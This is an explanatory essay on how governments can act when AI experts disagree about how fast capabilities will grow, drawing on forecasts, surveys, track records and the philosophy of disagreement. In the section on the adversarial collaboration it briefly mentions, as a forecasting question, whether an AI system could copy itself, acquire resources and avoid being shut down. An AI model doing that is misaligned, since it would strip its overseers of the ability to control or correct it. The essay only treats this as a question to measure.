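# How policymakers should act when AI experts disagree about how fast capabilities will grow

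## What AI experts disagree about and why it matters for policy

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will improve. Some expect AI systems to do all the work of AI research within two or three years, while others expect that to take decades or doubt that present methods will ever achieve it. Governments cannot avoid taking a position, because safety rules, research budgets, export controls and plans for schools all rest on some assumption about the capability trajectory, which is the path over time of what AI systems can do (as distinct from how widely people use them). A minister or legislator may have to make a decision now, even though two qualified advisers who have looked at the same data disagree about whether AI will bring enormous change before the next election.

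In November 2026 the podcaster Patel interviewed two experts together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI research, the better systems improve it further, and years of progress arrive in months. Both men had access to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the result of an eleven-week examination of a leading AI developer by an independent evaluation organisation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Kokotajlo and his co-authors took this as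 a reason to bring their forecast of fully automated AI research forward to 2027, and announced the change within a week (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Erdil still thought the evidence was too thin to justify high confidence in an explosion. Both agreed that either probability is high enough to call for a serious plan.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two forecasts can differ because the forecasters mean different things by the same words, accept different facts, hold different models of how progress works, or want different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, urge experts to make clear which of these divides them. (Language models drafted most of that review; the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

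The most avoidable disagreements come from definitions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. People who hold the same view can also seem to disagree because they emphasise different parts of it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* points out that someone worried about catastrophe will stress that AI could transform the world in a few years, while someone more conservative will stress that ten or twenty years is likelier. Both statements can be true of the same probability distribution. Clearer language doesn't end the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same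 organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as how much faster AI research now moves. METR's central estimate is a doubling, but Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Access to it would not settle everything, because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the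 company's early warning threshold.

Experts can accept the same measurements and still disagree about how to model progress. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Suppose one forecaster expects a steady trend, in which every future doubling takes seven months, and another expects an accelerating trend, in which the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings take 21 months on the steady trend and 19 on the accelerating one, a gap that noisy data would hide. Twenty doublings take nearly twelve years on the steady trend and just over five on the accelerating one. Unlike the steady trend, the accelerating one reaches an infinite time horizon in under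 six years, because its doubling times add up to 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list this problem among the "huge weaknesses" of their earlier forecasting method, because people disagree strongly about how far the time horizon trend will bend upwards, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. They add that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

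*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) takes the point about models further, tracing the divide more to beliefs about how technology changes over history, metaphors and "folk theories" than to technical knowledge. Its examples include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". This probably explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because evidence does change minds. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, after watching AI's progress in areas where a computer can check the answers, Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

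People can disagree about values even when they agree on the forecast. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation quite differently. Expertise in machine learning gives an adviser no special standing on how to make that trade-off, so a minister has good reason to ask for the forecast and the recommendation separately.

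### The three cruxes

A crux is a specific question whose answer would change an expert's forecast. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how fast capabilities grow once AI does AI research. The policy researcher Toner (2025) had earlier drawn up a similar list in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, but it included whether AI systems will remain tools or become something else instead of how fast AI spreads through the economy.

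The optimists' best argument for current methods is their record. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, have held over several orders of magnitude, and optimists see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. Doubters reply that steady improvement may still not produce the capabilities optimists expect. They think current systems lack a working model of the world and a grasp of cause and effect, and so do poorly on problems unlike those in their training data. Developers may also run out of good human-written text some time between 2026 and 2032. Some doubters go further and argue that current systems could not even invent the architecture that would have to replace them, so progress would depend on human insight.

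The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 researchers for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The poll predates the advances in mathematics that helped change Patel's mind, so it is a better guide to where opinion started than to where it stands now. Headlines are an even worse guide. Toner recalls stories in 2022 about deep learning "hitting a wall" that appeared very close to the launch of ChatGPT.

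Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can reliably handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long chains of steps. If they can, the doubters should revise their view, and if the models stay brittle despite the extra computing power, the optimists should revise theirs. Higher benchmark scores would not resolve the disagreement, since both sides expect them.

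Experts disagree about how quickly advanced AI would spread through the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and those who expect rapid change argue that a far more capable system could adapt itself to each workplace and remove obstacles to its own adoption. Those who expect slow change point to liability, regulation, public opposition and the time it takes to build robots and factories. The history of electrification supports their view, since productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged initial adoption by two to four decades.

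Sarma and colleagues concede that this crux may be hard to resolve step by step. Flat national productivity figures fit a technology that changes little, but they also fit the early years of one that will change a great deal, because firms must reorganise before they benefit. Users' impressions can also mislead. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Developers have long since replaced those tools, but users could still misjudge newer ones. The fast side would gain support if measured gains reached the aggregate statistics and adoption went deeper than pilot projects, and the slow side would gain support if much more capable systems ran into the same organisational barriers.

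Experts fall into three camps on takeoff, the growth in capabilities after AI takes over AI research. Gradualists argue that AI that speeds up research modestly must come before AI that speeds it up greatly, and that companies will deploy each generation, so the world will see the change coming over years. Those who expect a rapid takeoff reply that AI improving AI could compress years of progress into months or weeks, even inside a laboratory before any product appears. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to hold progress back even after full automation, perhaps for a decade or more.

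Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, can keep the loop going for many orders of magnitude. That depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research, so that more efficient software means proportionally more research effort. If doubling the total effort so far more than doubles software efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, growth slows and the loop dies out. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that a large acceleration would more likely than not follow.

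The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI performs and the pace of the resulting progress. Both matter because, as discoveries get harder, research may need more automation just to keep its old pace. Much of the earlier evidence came from staff at the leading companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) adds that the competitive culture around those companies amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people feared in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. METR's assessment is better evidence than staff opinion alone because the evaluators also examined internal performance data. However, Lorica notes that much of it concerns tasks with clear answers, and that nobody yet knows how well the findings apply to messier work.

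Experts who disagree widely about AI's future can still agree on what to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues this and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, help experts reach consensus. It acknowledges that some experts expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others consider it a normal technology.

### Fast capabilities and a slow economy

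Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three types by their answers. They divide one type, the advocates of a paradigm shift, into a nearer and a more sceptical end.

| Type of forecaster | Do current methods suffice? | Spread through the economy | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with incremental improvements | Rapid | Compressed by AI-driven research | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
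| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Not without targeted new architectures | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | No | No distinctive view | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slow | May be fast in laboratories only | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

An economic sceptic and a scaling maximalist may agree about when AI companies will develop each capability but disagree about when it will affect the economy. A capability first exists, usually inside one company. Businesses then build it into products and routines, and it affects wages, productivity or the balance of power only later. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. An employment ministry and a security agency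 might reasonably plan around different dates, since a system that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. If capabilities grew quickly while the economy changed slowly, a government would also find it hard to see the progress from outside, because the usual signs of change would be missing.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

If takeoff is rapid, the evidence that settles the disagreement may not arrive until takeoff is happening. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. Premature rules can burden small firms, entrench large ones and discourage research, and nobody will be able to measure how much research was lost. Late action could leave dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards.

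Forethought rejects two ways around the dilemma. One is to pick whichever credible forecast suits the government's existing plans. A mayor would make the same mistake by ignoring a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year because experts also consider it credible that it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, by which time only crude responses will probably remain. *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (Macgillivray, 2024) offers a precedent for acting anyway. In 1975 the US Congress set fuel economy standards without knowing whether carmakers could meet them, and real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022. The precedent is mixed, since the standards stagnated from 1985 to 2011, and a government that acts on weak evidence has to keep revising its policies.

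Likelihood, or how probable someone judges an outcome to be, is separate from confidence in that judgement. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how much experts agree. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen heads half the time can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone handed a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because they have almost no evidence. Ten new tosses of each coin should barely change the first estimate but could overturn the second.

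Deep uncertainty arises when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model that would give them. A government whose advisers disagree about whether AI research will enter a runaway feedback loop quite possibly faces deep uncertainty, unlike an insurer pricing car accidents.

In an invented example, the split panel, a government asks a panel of experts how likely it is that AI will be doing AI research with no human researchers by the end of 2029. Half of them answer 80% and half answer 10%. These figures are not estimates of the real chance. Each half forms a camp, a group of experts whose forecasts and reasons are close to each other's and far from the other group's. Because the question defines the outcome and the date and doesn't ask what the government should do, the members can disagree only about facts and models of progress. Their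 average answer is 45%. If every member had answered 45%, the average would be the same, but the experts would agree and a minister would have no rival explanation to worry about.

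## How far apart the forecasts are and which have held up

Experts give a range of forecasts rather than splitting evenly between two numbers. The fullest picture of their disagreement comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. At its public launch that November, the panel had 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. The Institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts but usually no special knowledge of the subject, and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought out the prominent people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

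The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time.) A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The quarter with the highest forecasts for drug discovery expected drugs discovered by AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest expected less than 10%.

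Profession explains little of the disagreement among forecasters. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. A minister therefore can't count on hearing the range of opinion just by inviting people from different professions.

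Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If you repeatedly picked an expert at random, and then an outcome at random from the range that expert considers possible, the outcomes would vary both because each expert is unsure and because the experts differ from one another. Across all the questions that let experts express a range, their own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and the differences between them for 51%.

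The split panel happens to give almost the same result. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the panel's average of 45% gives a total of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 0.125 of this, the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.9. The other 0.1225, or 49% of the total, comes from the gap between the camps. If every member had answered 45%, the total would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement. Even if a government learned which camp to trust, about half the uncertainty would remain on average.

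The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI directly in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039.

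The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, though this is only approximate because medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2047.

Opinion had shifted slightly since the first survey in the summer of 2025. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than that, and 11% fell by more, despite nine months of fast progress in AI.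 The direction is clearer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had brought its estimates forward in recent years, and that no group's forecasts looked especially reliable.

### How wording moves the answers

The best-known number from the launch of LEAP was wrong, or at least mislabelled. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

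The 23% is the share of votes that experts expected the rapid scenario to receive, and quoting it as the probability of rapid progress is a mistake. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could answer 23% because they expected that share of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would vote for rapid, and expected no such votes otherwise. After titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, pointed out the error, the Institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that its main findings stood. That is probably right, since few of the other findings depend on this question. Still, the 23% was the figure that bore most directly on how fast capabilities would grow.

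The scenarios' second weakness was that they had no option below the slow one, in which AI could still handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Someone who chose the slow scenario might therefore have expected steady improvement or almost none.

Wording had an even larger effect in the biggest survey of AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 with 2,778 participants. The median date was 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Respondents may have thought about law, custom and the wish to deal with a person when they read "occupation", but the numbers don't show how much of the gap that explains.

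The analysts' choices also affect the forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) starts from the fact that each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must then use judgement to fit a curve through each person's three points and to merge thousands of curves into one. The survey is now best read as history, since it closed before AI systems could do most of what they do today. Its lesson about question wording has held up better than its forecast dates. A government that commissions its own survey should ask the question in at least two ways and treat any large gap between the answers as part of the result.

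### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree mostly about the AI and hardly at all about the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and concluded the opposite. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to forecast growth, jobs and inequality, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The three scenarios closely resemble LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

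This design separates economists' disagreement about how likely rapid progress is (between scenarios) from their disagreement about what it would do to the economy (within scenarios). For American growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios made up 16.1% of the total variance and disagreement between scenarios only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the figures were 39.7% within scenarios and 0.2% between them.

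Economists disagree about how fast capabilities will grow. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a 17% to 60% chance. That disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't think capabilities matter much to growth, at least by 2030. Their median forecast was 2.0% a year under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. The chance of rapid progress would be the most important number in the forecast for someone who believes it would bring growth of 30% a year, as some writers have suggested it could. Few people in the sample believed this, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year in this part of the analysis to stop outliers from dominating it.

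The sample is small. Of the 4,866 experts the team contacted, 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, and 121, including 69 economists, met the criteria for inclusion. Respondents could also have imagined different systems under the same label. Karger and colleagues accept that this would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, but they think the effect was limited because respondents' written reasons described fairly similar systems.

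The result suggests that a better forecast of capabilities would help a finance or employment ministry less than it might hope. Economists would still give it very different advice even if everyone knew that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. A security agency plans around capabilities themselves, so the disagreement that matters to it is the economists' range of 17% to 60%.

### Which forecasts have held up

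The most careful scoring so far is of forecasts made in 2022 at the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity. They also answered many short-run questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. On those 38, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated progress on three standard tests, which cover competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading long texts. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.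 Experts had given that an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the three tests and the Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%.

People who knew of those misses repeated them. In its fourth LEAP survey, in late 2025, the Institute asked what AI's best score would be on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, a new OpenAI model had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest.

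In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. The table adds figures from LEAP to some of Todd's comparisons.

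| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Solution of a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median LEAP expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
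| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on national output and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

As the last row shows, forecasters who expected the economy to carry on more or less as normal were right, including Todd. So far, forecasters who expected fast change have been more accurate about capabilities, while those who expected slow change have been more accurate about the economy. An economic sceptic would have predicted this pattern.

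Todd's scorecard is less systematic than the tournament. Todd had already argued publicly that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and chose which forecasts to compare. Todd reports misses too, including a 7% chance for the mathematical result by the end of 2027, which Todd calls "woefully off". The verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check, because they rarely state an event and a date precisely enough to score. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for longer forecasts, but if it did, something a chief executive expected in four years would take four to 12.

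The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and many readers thought extreme, has held up well by comparison. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events had moved at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They were assessing their own forecast, but Todd accepts the figure and notes that the scenario was too cautious on revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company's revenue was running at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

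### What a good short-run record can show

These results are good evidence about the next year or two. Forecasters who have underestimated progress on almost every measure of capability, and have not changed their method since, are probably still underestimating it. It's much less clear what the results imply about 2040, or about whether AI research will enter a runaway feedback loop.

A resolved forecast helps observers choose between two camps only if the camps made different predictions. If one camp gave an event a 60% chance, the other gave it 20%, and the event happens, observers should triple the odds they give the first camp over the second. If both camps had given it 60%, the event would not help show which of them is right about 2040, however impressive it was. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-run questions was not clearly related to how much long-run danger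 they saw in AI.

The misses on different measures are also related. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to the history of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Someone who failed to foresee reasoning models would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and the length of tasks AI can complete, so those misses are closer to one mistake than to several. Todd describes this mistake in his own forecasts, many of which lay halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

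A benchmark is also a poor substitute for what policymakers want to know. In the fifth LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to beat their own score on a forecasting test by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, and the Institute called them the most bullish group in its summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of these superforecasters thought an early win would mean little. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and many of the questions concerned weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps a machine. The superforecasters' date was early partly because they thought the test was easy to beat. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection comes from the Institute's own full report.

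### Why debate leaves the gap open

A government could bring disagreeing experts together, which might help if they disagreed because they hadn't heard one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in 2023, when it had 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reported the results of this "adversarial collaboration", as researchers call it, in 2024.

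The collaboration changed neither group's forecasts much. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (roughly, human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lasting disagreement, because participants came to understand the other side's arguments reasonably well. The two groups' short-run forecasts also differed too little to account for much of the gap.

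Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated that answering even the best question would close only a small part of the gap.

The groups did differ in how they expected the long run to go and in the general outlook behind those expectations. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim of sudden catastrophe needs very strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was reason enough to expect trouble. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon the harm would come. When the Institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over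 the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The study had only 22 participants, most of whom already held firm views, so it can't show that debate never works. It also concerned risk more than speed, and it took place before most of the progress that has since changed people's minds. Even so, a government with a split panel shouldn't expect another round of meetings to bring the panel to agree on one number. It would learn more by asking each camp what it expects in the next 12 months that the other does not.

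### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts most recently shifted in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. The estimate uses an index that combines many capability tests. The evaluators also interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing and computing power. According to Lorica, they are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. They tentatively guess that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

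Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.) Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than usual, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model in which these two matter equally, tripling the output without more computing power takes 3 × 3 = 9 times the labour.

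Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but this should not reassure anyone too much, because programmers have misjudged such speed-ups before. If the true acceleration is METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, the same arithmetic implies that methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes only a little over three times the labour.

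Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the most aggressive version of their model, an effect that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They also put the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

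Several simple extrapolations produced dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of them start from METR's findings or from Anthropic's data about itself. The authors published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not work out why their earlier model had failed. An observation that a model assigned a probability below 4% may mean that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to recheck the observation. Outsiders can't do that because most of the evidence is redacted.

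Since METR's report, there has been no comparable group forecast from people who expect slower change. The closest is Erdil's estimate from the same month, and the larger surveys are older.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Above 50% within three years |
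| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 10 to 20% within three years |
| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Progress by 2030 best matches the rapid scenario | 14% on average |

The AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts are forecasting fairly similar machines, and the Project's standard is, if anything, higher. Yet the Project gives at least a 35% chance that such machines will arrive 12 or more years before the date by which the LEAP panel gives them a 20% chance. Part of the gap exists because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report. The panel's question also contributes, because a majority of the panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. These differences seem unlikely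 to explain the whole gap.

The AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and nobody has slowed development. The panel's 2050 forecast can't be checked for decades, but its experts also made one that will resolve much sooner. They gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while the superforecasters said 2028. In May 2026, the longest tasks AI had been measured completing at that rate were just over three hours. If that length doubles every seven months, as the 50% time horizon did until 2025, it will pass eight hours early in 2027.

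## What a non-expert should believe when experts disagree

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before anyone can check most of these forecasts. In the meantime, a minister has to judge how much the experts' disagreement itself should affect what he or she believes. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. A minister is not an AI researcher's peer, but the arguments about peers help show what someone who can't judge the evidence should do differently.

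### Disagreement between equals

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends at a restaurant who each work out in their heads each person's share of the bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen concludes that both should treat the two answers as about equally likely. This is the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's judgement as much weight as their own.

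The friend who got $43 may still find their calculation convincing. But before doing it, that friend would have said that if the two of them disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong, knowing that each would find their own calculation convincing. Since the friend expected to feel convinced, feeling that way now is no reason to change the estimate.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports the same view with the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would be almost certain of being the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because neither friend has checked any of the results.

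Suppose one friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The other friend can surely ignore that, which seems to be a problem for the equal weight view. Elga agrees that the friend can ignore it, because before doing the sum, either of them would have said that an absurd-looking answer was probably wrong. Christensen adds that comparing a share with the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic, so the friend who got $43 has a reason to distrust the $450 that doesn't depend on $43 being correct.

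A more worrying objection is that people would have to abandon most of their opinions about politics, religion and philosophy, since equally able people reject them. Christensen mostly accepts this, because disagreement is common where evidence is thin or people are bad at judging it, and both are good reasons to be less confident. The view may also count against itself. The philosopher Weatherson points out that it is a philosophical position too, so its supporters ought to lose some confidence in it when equally able philosophers reject it.

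In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defends the steadfast view, that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. Two equally good judges of evidence can differ in how well they judge a particular case, just as two equally skilled chess players don't always draw. Kelly uses the example of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice with two popular answers. A student who has studied all the arguments finds that experts are evenly divided. In an imaginary world with the same arguments, every expert happens to prefer the same answer. Kelly thinks the student should believe the same thing in both worlds, because only the arguments bear on the answer.

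Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher who keeps his views despite able opponents, is inclined to think he has some "incommunicable insight" that they lack. Christensen, who quotes this, replies that the opponents could say the same. He adds that if 17 experts in mental arithmetic all got $45, it would be irrational for the friend who got $43 to refuse to budge, even if $43 were correct. People always know they could be mistaken, and actual disagreement makes it more likely that they are.

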